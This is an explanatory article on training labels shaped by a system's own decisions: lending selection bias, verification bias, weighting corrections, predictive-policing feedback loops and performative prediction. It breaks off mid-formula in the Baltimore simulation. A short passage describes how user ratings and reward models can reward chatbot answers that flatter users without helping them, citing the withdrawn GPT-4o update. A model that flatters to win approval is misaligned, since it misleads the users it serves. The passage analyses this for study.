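# Training labels produced by a system's own decisions: from arrests and fraud flags to chatbot ratings

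## How a system comes to produce its own labels

A machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults, crimes or useful answers learns from labels, which are records of how earlier cases turned out. In lending, policing, fraud control, content moderation and chatbot conversations, an earlier decision by a model or an official often determined which outcomes were recorded, and sometimes what was recorded about them. Textbooks usually assume instead that the labels would have been the same whatever the model did. Research on the consequences of this dependence on earlier decisions uses several names, including selection bias, verification bias, selective labels and feedback loops.

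Lending gives the simplest case. Monedo, a financial technology company, received 59,593 applications for small loans from customers in Spain. It accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047 through its usual process, and approved the other 1,967 at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, counted a loan as bad if the customer was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. Of the loans approved through the usual process, 39 per cent were bad, compared with 66 per cent of those approved at random. The figure for rejected applicants is unknown, because someone without a loan has nothing to repay. Without the random sample, Monedo would have had only the 39 per cent figure, and few published studies have had such a sample.

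The same gap in the data also makes tests of a model misleading. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, about 1.4 per cent of the loans a scoring model approved appeared to be bad when it was tested on previously accepted applicants. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21 per cent.

The lender here is a *deciding system*: a model, a person or both together, whose decisions affect which outcomes are later recorded and how they are recorded. The system includes both the score and the loan officer who overrules it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe predictions, human decisions and outcomes as one such system, whose stored history supplies the training data for the next model. Repayment is an *endogenous label*, a recorded outcome that depends partly on the decision of the system that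 will be trained or judged on it. The *target* is the quantity one wants to learn, which for the lender is whether an applicant would repay if the loan were made. The recorded outcome can differ from the target for other reasons too. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give the example of courts, which care about reoffending but have data on re-arrest.

### Selection, detection and elicitation

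A decision can affect a label in three ways. One is selection, where the outcome is visible after one decision but hidden after the other. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called such data *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on these records estimates the chance of the outcome only among people who had already received the favourable decision. Its users may assume that the estimate applies to everyone who comes up for a decision.

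A lender can observe repayment only on the loans it makes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When the model would have rejected an applicant the human loan officers had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. When the model would have approved an applicant the officers had rejected, there was no loan, so the company had no repayment record to check.

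In detection, a case is labeled positive only if someone examined it and found something, and unexamined cases go into the data as negatives. Arrest records and many hospital datasets work this way. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) cites sepsis models for which patients who did not get the relevant laboratory test count as free of the disease. One reason to include untested patients is that a model trained only on tested ones might be fit only for the small fraction whom doctors test. But if doctors test one group less than another at the same risk, the missed cases in that group become false negatives in the training data. The model then underrates the group's risk, and doctors who follow the model test that group even less. However, Chang and colleagues show that unequal testing creates no gap in accuracy if the two groups have the same features and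 the same relation between features and disease, which they consider unlikely in practice.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) puts lending, hiring and predictive policing in one class, because in all three a case enters the training data only after a positive decision. For anyone repairing the data, the gaps are easier to find in lending and hiring than in policing. A refused applicant's record has a blank where the outcome would be, while an unpatrolled street shows zero recorded crimes, the same as a street where no crime happened.

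Elicitation can occur even when every case has a label, because the system's output changes the reaction that becomes the label. For example, a chatbot user who rates every answer may give a thumbs-up to advice that follows a compliment, but not to the same advice without one. Pagan and colleagues describe a related effect in lending, where a lender that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The lender's decision changes the target itself, since the borrower really does default, whereas an elicited rating can rise without the user getting any more help.

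Many real labels arise by more than one route. Bail data are selective, and when the recorded outcome is re-arrest rather than a missed court date, they also depend on detection, because an offence counts only if the police catch it. Confirmed fraud is a detection label when an investigation follows a flag, but blocking the payment makes it a selection problem. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a fraud detector built around a language model, notes that its substitute labels do not show whether any individual blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. Moderation data depend on detection because they treat removed posts as violations and unreviewed posts as acceptable. Removal also prevents a post from drawing further reports or harmless replies that might have shown whether it was a violation. Users can click only on items the site displays, and their clicks also depend on the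 headline and the item's position on the page. Thumbs-up ratings are elicited, and they come only from users who choose to press the button.

Medical researchers met this problem, which they call *verification bias*, decades before machine learning researchers did. To find out how accurate a screening test is, they compare it with a definitive examination, but doctors tend to order that examination only after a worrying screening result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Men have a biopsy only if their PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so doctors have little information on cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study with this bias makes a test appear to miss fewer diseased patients and give more false alarms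 than it really does. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26 per cent, and another of 112 studies in major journals that found it in 54 per cent.

### The gap in numbers

In what follows, x is what the record holds about a case, D is the decision, T is the target and Y is the recorded label. R is 1 if someone observes the outcome and 0 if nobody does. The *propensity* p is the probability that R is 1 for a case with features x. In selection, Y equals T when R is 1 and is blank otherwise. In detection, Y equals R times T, so an unexamined case gets a zero whatever the value of T. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this formula for selective labels in general. In elicitation, Y depends on D even if R is 1 for every case.

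For detection labels, *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines the propensity as the chance that a true positive gets its label. This equals the chance that a case with features x is searched, provided the search finds every true positive and the decision to search depends only on x.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 with a long credit history and 400 with a short one.

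| | Long history | Short history | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would default if they got a loan | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Propensity p (chance of a loan) | 0.9 | 0.25 | |
| Loans | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Defaults on record | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| Defaults on record, each counted 1/p times | 60 | 160 | 220 |

The mean of T is 22 per cent. The lender sees 94 defaults on 640 loans, or 14.7 per cent. Had these been insurance claims, of which the insurer investigated 640 and booked the rest as honest, the same 94 hits would have given a recorded fraud rate of 9.4 per cent. For selective labels the size of the error follows from a short identity:

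mean of Y among observed cases = mean of T + Cov(R, T) / mean of R

In the example, the covariance is about −0.047 and the mean of R is 0.64, and dividing the first by the second gives the shortfall of 7.3 percentage points. The shortfall disappears only if observation and target are uncorrelated. Ten times as many applicants under the same lending policy would not change it.

### Weighting and its limits

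The last row of the table applies *inverse propensity weighting*, which estimates the mean of T as

(1/N) Σ R·Y/p

The sum runs over all N cases, but unobserved cases contribute zero. The lender observes a fraction p of applicants of a given kind and counts each observed applicant 1/p times, so the two factors cancel. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) interprets the weight as counting an observed case once for itself and again for the unobserved cases it represents. Here, a borrower with a short history counts four times, once as a borrower and three times for applicants the lender rejected.

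The cancelling fails where p is zero, so the method requires *positivity*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If the lender refused all 400 applicants with short histories, the formula would return 60 defaults in 1,000, or 6 per cent, because it would in effect assume that none of those 400 people would default. That is further from the truth than the raw average of 10 per cent. Some violations arise by chance in a finite sample, but *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains that a larger sample does not help when a rule always excludes a group, because there is nobody similar left to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. The cases that people find easiest to refuse never acquire a label. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for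 murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

A model with a fixed cut-off violates positivity, because cases below the cut-off have no chance of being labelled. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an example of how badly retraining can then go. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, nine in ten belong to one type and the rest to another, and the model has a single adjustable weight that raises the minority's score and lowers the majority's. If the lender could see every outcome, retraining would set the weight to zero and the model would treat both types alike. But a lender that starts from any positive weight lends only to the minority, so it sees only their repayments. Retraining on those raises the weight to its maximum. The model then predicts as confidently as it can that the majority will default, and the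 lender keeps refusing them. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model. The paper's wider subject is what happens when people do, and their responses change the population the model selects from.

Very small propensities also make weighted estimates unreliable. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* weighted hospital records by the chance that doctors had ordered each of several blood tests. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, 626 patient episodes had an estimated chance below 1 per cent, and the three that were measured had to represent them all. Weighting left 1,767 measured episodes with the statistical precision of about 645 equally weighted ones. It raised the estimated rate of positive results from 9.28 to 10.87 per cent, but capping the extreme weights lowered it to 8.54 per cent, below the unweighted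 estimate.

Weighting by recorded features also assumes that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that among cases with the same x, whether a label is missing does not depend on the value it would have had. Many corrections for verification bias rely on this assumption, including the two resampling methods introduced in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025). If the assumption fails, the labels are *missing not at random*. Suppose loan officers interview the 400 applicants with short histories from the earlier example. They still grant 100 loans, but they spot many of the bad risks, so 20 borrowers default instead of 40. The interviews are not recorded, so p is still 0.25 and the weighted total is 60 + 80 defaults, or 14 per cent, when the true rate is 22 per cent. The correct propensities are 20/160 for people who would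 default and 80/240 for people who would repay, but they can't be calculated without the missing outcomes.

Credit data often have this defect. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom staff reject by hand because of a county court judgment that isn't available to the scoring model. They also tested reweighting as a way to predict how well models would do on Monedo's random sample. Across four measures, it did slightly worse on average than ignoring the rejected applicants, but it did better on the two that matter most to a lender.

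When doctors choose whom to test for reasons missing from a model's data, the model can rank untested patients less accurately than guessing would. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones. The proposed explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the procedure mainly when something else looks wrong, so within the tested group a normal ECG can go with disease. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because untested patients had no definitive diagnosis and the outcome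 used for them was a major cardiac event within 30 days.

Statisticians have a remedy for labels missing not at random, but it requires a *shadow variable*, a feature that predicts the outcome but has no influence on selection once the outcome and the other features are fixed. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. This is a general problem in lending, because a lender that selects for repayment will use the characteristics that predict it.

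### From ratings to rewards

This weighting does not correct for elicitation. Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users each rate one answer, and that 600 of the answers help. When the answers are worded plainly, 80 per cent of the users who got help and 20 per cent of the others press thumbs-up, 560 people in all. When the same answers also praise the user, those shares rise to 90 and 50 per cent, or 740 people. Approval rises by 18 percentage points, although the answers help the same number of people. Because every user gives a rating, every p is 1 and every weight is 1, so the weighted mean equals the raw mean.

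Developers can turn such ratings into a training reward. People cannot rate every answer that a chatbot produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. For thumbs-up data, it estimates the probability of a thumbs-up given the user's message and the answer. For data in which people choose the better of two answers, the usual version gives each answer a score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If people gave higher ratings to answers that praised them, the reward model gives such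 answers higher scores too. A reward based on ratings from real users of a system already in service is a *deployment-feedback reward*. Some of the ratings used for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came from such users.

To decide whether a new version should replace the old one, companies commonly run an *A/B test*. They randomly assign users to one version or the other and compare an average, such as the share of answers with a thumbs-up. The two groups differ only by chance, so the difference in averages estimates the version's effect on the recorded outcome. D'Amour discusses a similar trial for high-stakes decisions, in which a randomly chosen part of the cases gets AI advice and the rest get none. The trial can show which arm makes the less harmful errors even though refused cases leave no outcome, provided that the outcome depends only on the decision and not on how it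 was reached. A borrower's repayment may well meet that condition, but a rating also depends on how the answer is worded. An A/B test of the two chatbots above would correctly report a gain of 18 points in approval, but it would not show that the number of people helped was still 600.

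## Mathematical models of the arrest loop

When a police department keeps retraining a crime forecast on the incidents its own patrols find, a small difference in recorded crime between areas can become a large one, even if actual crime never changes. Lum and Isaac had already found this effect in a simulation of drug policing in Oakland. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained it with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

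### One officer and two areas

The city in the model has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. The share of A balls, written s below, is therefore the propensity for A, meaning the probability that the officer goes there. If 30 of 50 balls belong to A, the propensity is 0.6. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A when sent to A and λ_B when sent to B. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball of that area's colour. Any crime in the other area that day is not recorded.

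If the two crime rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A settles in the long run at a random value between 0 and 1. That value follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of records the two areas had at the start.

To see why, we can ignore the days when the officer finds nothing. Each new record then comes from A with probability s, and the model becomes the urn that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 to describe contagious disease. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the next two records both come from A with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. They both come from B with the same probability, which leaves one third for one of each. From this start, every possible split is equally likely after any number of records. If the share is 60 per cent today, its expected value tomorrow is also 60 per cent, so it has no tendency to return to one half.

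A larger archive makes the long-run result depend less on chance but preserves any bias already in the records. With 60 starting records from A and 40 from B, A's long-run share of records has a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of about 5 points, even though each area has half the crime.

When the rates are unequal, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols with probability 1, so luck does not affect the final outcome. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rates are 10 and 11 per cent. The second area has 52 per cent of the crime but eventually gets every patrol.

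The reason is that the difference in crime counts twice, once in how often the officer visits and again in how much each visit finds. Suppose the patrols are already split 11 to 10, in line with crime. The new records then arrive in the ratio 11 × 11 to 10 × 10, or 121 to 100, which moves the patrols further towards the first area. In general, when the urn holds T balls, one day changes the share by about

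(λ_A − λ_B) · s(1 − s) / T

on average. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, calls the part of such an expression that depends on s the drift, and proves for a broad class of urns that the share settles where the drift is zero and would push it back after a small disturbance. Here the drift is zero only at s = 0 and s = 1. If A has more crime, the drift is positive everywhere in between, so the share can settle only at 1. With equal rates the drift is zero everywhere, which is why any split can persist.

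However, the records can take a very long time to approach this limit. On the average path, the lower area's records grow as the 10/11 power of the higher area's, so the ratio between them doubles only when the higher area's records have multiplied by 2¹¹, or 2,048. An officer who starts with ten records for each area and finds a crime every nine or ten days would need nearly 800 years to reach a two-to-one split. The split comes much sooner when the gap between the areas' crime rates is wider and crime is more frequent. At 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, the rates Ensign and colleagues use for two areas of Oakland, it takes about 80 days.

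Whether concentrating patrols is a mistake depends on the department's aim. If the only aim is to find as many crimes as possible, the single officer should always go to the area with the higher crime rate. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, point out that Ensign and colleagues implicitly use a different standard, that patrols should be proportional to crime. Elzayn and colleagues' own standard is that someone who commits a crime should face the same chance of arrest in every district. Under any of these aims, the records are a bad measure of crime, because they eventually show all crime occurring in an area that has only 52 per cent of it. And when the two areas have equal crime rates, the department gains nothing from the lopsided patrols that an unlucky start can produce.

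### Reports from residents

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who call whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose these reports come in at the true rates of the two areas, and that the department gives weight w_d to each discovered incident and w_r to each reported one. The long-run share then solves

w_d(λ_A − λ_B)s(1 − s) + w_r[λ_A(1 − s) − λ_B·s] = 0

The first term is the drift from discoveries, which pushes s towards the area with more crime. The second is the drift from reports, which is zero only when s equals the correct share, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). If A has more crime, the first term is still positive at that point, so s must settle somewhat above the correct share.

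For the two Oakland areas, with equal weights, the equation becomes

0.87s² + 5.64s − 3.69 = 0

Its root between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so Area A gets 59.9 per cent of patrols in the long run, when 56.7 per cent would match its share of crime. This is a much smaller error than sending every patrol there. The error shrinks as reports get more weight relative to discoveries. If reports count for a tenth as much as discoveries, Area A's share of patrols rises to 78.9 per cent, and if they count ten times as much, it falls to 57.0 per cent. The error doesn't vanish as long as discoveries have any weight, which is what Ensign and colleagues mean when they say that reports can reduce the feedback but not remove it.

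The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report the same fraction of crimes, which makes reports look more reliable than they may be. If residents of one area report a smaller fraction, the second term moves patrols towards each area's share of calls rather than its share of crimes.

### Filtering the discoveries

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before the model learns from them, with a larger share discarded in areas where the model sends police more often. In the urn model, the department can do this by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime and adding the new record only if the second ball is a different colour from the first.

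An incident in A then survives with probability 1 − s, and one in B with probability s. The chance that a day adds a record is

for A: s · λ_A · (1 − s)

for B: (1 − s) · λ_B · s

Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however the patrols are currently split. The drift becomes s(1 − s)[λ_A(1 − s) − λ_B·s], which pushes the share towards λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) from either side. Whatever the archive contained at the start, the second area ends up with 52 per cent of patrols when the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, and each area gets half when the rates are equal.

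This is inverse propensity weighting done by deleting incidents. In A, the propensity is s and the survival probability is 1 − s, which equals s(1 − s) × 1/s. In B, the propensity is 1 − s and the survival probability is s, which equals s(1 − s) × 1/(1 − s). Each incident therefore counts in proportion to 1/p, where p is its area's propensity, and the common factor s(1 − s) cancels when the department compares the areas. With more than two areas, 1 − p is no longer proportional to 1/p, so the department has to keep each incident with probability c/p, where c is no larger than the smallest propensity. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so they need no filter. If the department filters only the discoveries in the Oakland calculation, the long-run share falls from 59.9 per cent to the correct 56.7 per cent.

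When crime rates are equal, the filter discards half of all discoveries if patrols are evenly split and 82 per cent if they are split 90 to 10. A department that starts with a very lopsided record will therefore correct it slowly.

### PredPol

Commercial forecasts are more complicated than an urn. The best-known is PredPol, a company's algorithm of the same name, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give its formula. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the rate of crime in box n at time t as

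λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in the box, at times t_i. The background rate μ_n is high if the box had many recorded crimes over the past 365 days. The second part is borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. The software re-estimates these quantities every day and shows officers the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

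An incident that a patrol discovers therefore raises the forecast for its box in two ways. The estimated rate immediately jumps by θω, and the background rate stays higher while the incident is in the 365-day window. The formula has no term for where police were. Earthquake models don't need one because "you have seismographs everywhere", a remark that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats.

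Ensign and colleagues tested their filter on PredPol in simulation. They treated the algorithm as a black box and changed only which incidents it received. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same area without the filter, but with it the algorithm could learn the true crime rates. The filter therefore also works with a more complicated learner than the urn, though a simulation can't establish whether real officers find crime the way it assumes.

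It is less clear how much PredPol's users depended on crimes that officers discovered themselves. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the company's data included such crimes. But the Los Angeles trial by Mohler and colleagues covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly hear about from victims. Elzayn and colleagues note that such systems are often proprietary, and that outsiders can't tell whether they train on arrests or on emergency calls.

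### What the filter takes for granted

The most important assumption is that an officer finds crime at its true rate wherever the department sends them. Suppose two areas have the same amount of drug dealing, but it happens on the street in A and indoors in B, so an officer on patrol notices 60 per cent of it in A and 30 per cent in B. The filter corrects for how often the officer goes to each area but not for the share of crime the officer notices there, so the repaired urn settles with two thirds of patrols in A. The same happens if officers stop and search people more readily in one area than in the other. As with the unrecorded interview in the earlier loan example, the correction needs to use the chance that an officer both looked and found something, but the department uses only the chance that an officer looked.

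It also requires data on where the officers were. In the Los Angeles trial, officers visited the boxes when they had free time and chose their own tactics there. The forecast's recommendation would therefore be a poor proxy for the propensity, though the officers did log when they entered and left a box.

The filter also fails if patrols follow a fixed ranking. In the urn model, this would mean that the officer always goes to the area with more records instead of drawing a ball. If A starts with 11 records and B with 10, every patrol goes to A, whichever area has more crime, because only A's count can grow. B's propensity is zero, so positivity fails. Directed patrols based on a list of the top 20 boxes have the same problem for every box that never makes the list. A department that wanted to use the filter would have to send some patrols at random.

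With many officers, the correction depends on how the number of offenders found grows with the number of officers. Elzayn and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, officers stop people at random, so twice as many officers find twice as many offenders, and dividing by the number of officers is correct. In the other, officers go straight to offenders, so the number found is the number of officers or the number of crimes, whichever is smaller. Suppose that in this second case two districts each have 10 crimes a day, and the department sends 20 officers to one and 5 to the other. They find 10 and 5, and dividing by the number of officers gives 0.5 and 1, so the district with fewer officers appears to have twice as much crime. The department found every crime in the first district, but in the second it learned only that there were at least 5.

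A learner can use that difference if it knows the general shape of the distribution of crime counts. Elzayn and colleagues prove that when daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, a department can always use its current best estimates and still converge to the best allocation that meets their fairness standard. The Poisson distribution fit the districts well in records of crimes reported in Philadelphia from 2006 to 2016. They also show that without some such assumption, any method guaranteed to reach a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn, which no city would do.

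Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, argue that the filter suits systems trained on arrests, but that it is unclear whether it applies to newer ones that also use the weather, the season or the locations of liquor stores. Some of the researchers work for SoundThinking, which sells patrol software. The weather needs no correction, because patrols don't affect it. But the filter acts on the incidents a model learns to predict, and a model that learns to predict police discoveries from the locations of liquor stores will still learn where police have been looking. More importantly, SoundThinking's product predicts serious crimes, most of which citizens report, and this weakens the loop for the same reason that reports do in the urn.

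The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Crime rates in the model stay the same however many patrols an area gets, whereas police hope patrols will reduce crime.

### Performative prediction

A more general theory covers predictions that change the data they are later tested on, including cases where the outcomes themselves change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

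θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce.

One of their examples shows that a model can be stable under retraining without being optimal. Without a model, the outcome occurs in 60 per cent of one kind of case and 40 per cent of another. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for the first kind, and the prediction partly fulfils itself, so the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.3θ. (The base rates and the strength of 0.3 are chosen here for illustration, and the second kind mirrors the first.) Training on data from before the model gives θ = 0.1. Retraining gives 0.13, then 0.139, and the sequence converges to about 0.143. At that point the prediction for the first kind matches the true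 rate of 64.3 per cent, so retraining no longer changes the model. The optimal value, however, is θ = 0.25, which has an average squared error of 0.225 against 0.230. It predicts 75 per cent for the first kind when the true figure is 67.5, but it moves outcomes further from an even chance, which makes them easier to predict. In this theory, "optimal" refers only to the loss and doesn't mean that the people whose outcomes the model has shifted are better off.

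Retraining does not always settle. Suppose that an outcome happens whenever the model gives it less than an even chance, and never happens otherwise. The retrained model will then alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, β how strongly changes in the data alter the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Stable and optimal models also lie close together when ε is small enough relative to the other constants.

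Retraining can converge to the worst model available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show with a constructed problem in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version with simple numbers, a model with parameter θ produces a data value of 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data value. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest data value, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round and approaches zero. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −θ²/4, which is highest when θ is zero.

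Developers still tend to look for stable models, because they are easier to find and to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, the developer has to know what data every other model would have produced.

In the basic theory, the data depend only on the current model, whereas the urn model includes every past record. The arrest loop runs much faster without earlier records. Suppose the department retrains only on its latest batch of discoveries, and each batch is large enough for luck to average out. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, each round multiplies the ratio of patrols in the higher-crime area to patrols in the other by 1.1. Starting from an even split, the higher-crime area has about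 92 per cent of patrols after 25 rounds.

With equal crime rates, every split of patrols is stable in this version. With unequal rates, there are two stable points, all patrols in A or all in B, and at one of them, every officer is in the area with less crime. A small shift of patrols from there toward the other area would grow, but a department at this point never sends anyone to the other area. Both points are also optimal in the theory's sense if the loss measures how well the forecast predicts where the next recorded incident will be. At either point, the forecast puts every incident in the patrolled area, and every recorded incident is there, so the department would never find an error by checking its forecast against new records.

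## Policing: simulations on city data and a field trial

Police records can't show which crimes are missing from them, so a test of the arrest loop needs an estimate of crime from another source. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated the number of illegal drug users in each small square of Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

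Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records and counted how often it would have flagged each grid square in 2011. Black people would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in every group.

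In this first run, the algorithm reproduced a pattern that was already in the records. There was no loop, because patrols had no effect on what police recorded. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm had sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then exceeded the rate elsewhere by more than it had in the first run. Since the 20 per cent was an assumption, the run doesn't show how fast a real department's forecasts would drift.

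The survey also measures drug crime imperfectly. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that national rates may not fit Oakland and that some people hide their drug use from surveys, though they argue that people have much more reason to hide it from the police. The survey counts users, whereas police also arrest sellers, often away from where they live. Some of the 200-fold gap may therefore reflect where drugs are sold in public.

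PredPol objected that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its predictions. Isaac replied in *Human in the Loop* (2018) that he and Lum had chosen drug crime because it was the only offence with an outside measure to compare against. He also cited an email in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that drug crimes were among the offences the company could predict. Oakland never tested the software because its police turned down predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

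The news outlet The Markup later analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its low-income population. These records show where the software directed police, but we can't tell from them whether it was wrong without an independent measure of crime.

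### When victims supply the data

If the problem comes from using arrest data, a natural remedy is to train only on crimes that victims report. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this with a simulation of Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents across all 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes at each district's victimisation rate, then randomly deleted some so that the share remaining matched the district's reporting rate.

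The simulation fed the reported crimes to two forecasting methods, one of the same type as PredPol's and one that simply averaged recent counts. Both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true crime rate. Some hotspots that belonged in districts with high crime and low reporting were predicted in districts with medium crime and high reporting instead. The first method had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the simulated crimes, so a badly chosen model can't explain much of the error.

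The simulation has no patrols, and its error neither grows nor shrinks from one round to the next. If two areas each have 100 burglaries, but residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, a forecast based on reports will always assign twice as many patrols to the first area. Relying on reports removes the feedback loop created by police discoveries, but it doesn't correct this error.

The reporting rate p is a propensity, so in principle a department could count each report 1/p times, but it would need a good estimate of p for every district. Bogotá's survey has only about 500 respondents per district, and only the victims among them can say whether they reported the crime. The equivalent American survey covers around 95,000 households, but the government publishes results only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

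Guessing which areas report less crime is also risky. One American study cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. But Isaac cites British and American research that found lower reporting among most non-white victims. Police can also reject reports. The 2024 paper *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes this in Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all.

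Reports can also depend on policing, although the urn calculation in the previous section assumed they do not. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54 per cent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A victim's report is therefore also an endogenous label, although it depends on patrols much less directly than an arrest does.

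Without a victim survey, a city can still look for areas whose reporting is unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records. The paper notes that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime. If all the areas in a comparison group under-report equally, none will stand out.

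### Baltimore

Neither of these studies compared PredPol with the usual alternative, *hot-spot policing*, in which police patrol the places that have had the most crime recently. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Baltimore. It represented hot-spot policing with two density maps, which put a small bump at the location of each recorded crime and add the bumps up. One map used the past month of crime and the other used at least a year. PredPol used the same long history as the second map but gave more weight to recent crimes.

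The simulation starts on 1 January 2019 and runs for 300 days. Each algorithm first places officers using every recorded crime from the year before. From then on it learns only of crimes that the simulated patrols detect and, in half the settings, of a random 40 per cent that residents report. The chance that patrols detect a crime is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

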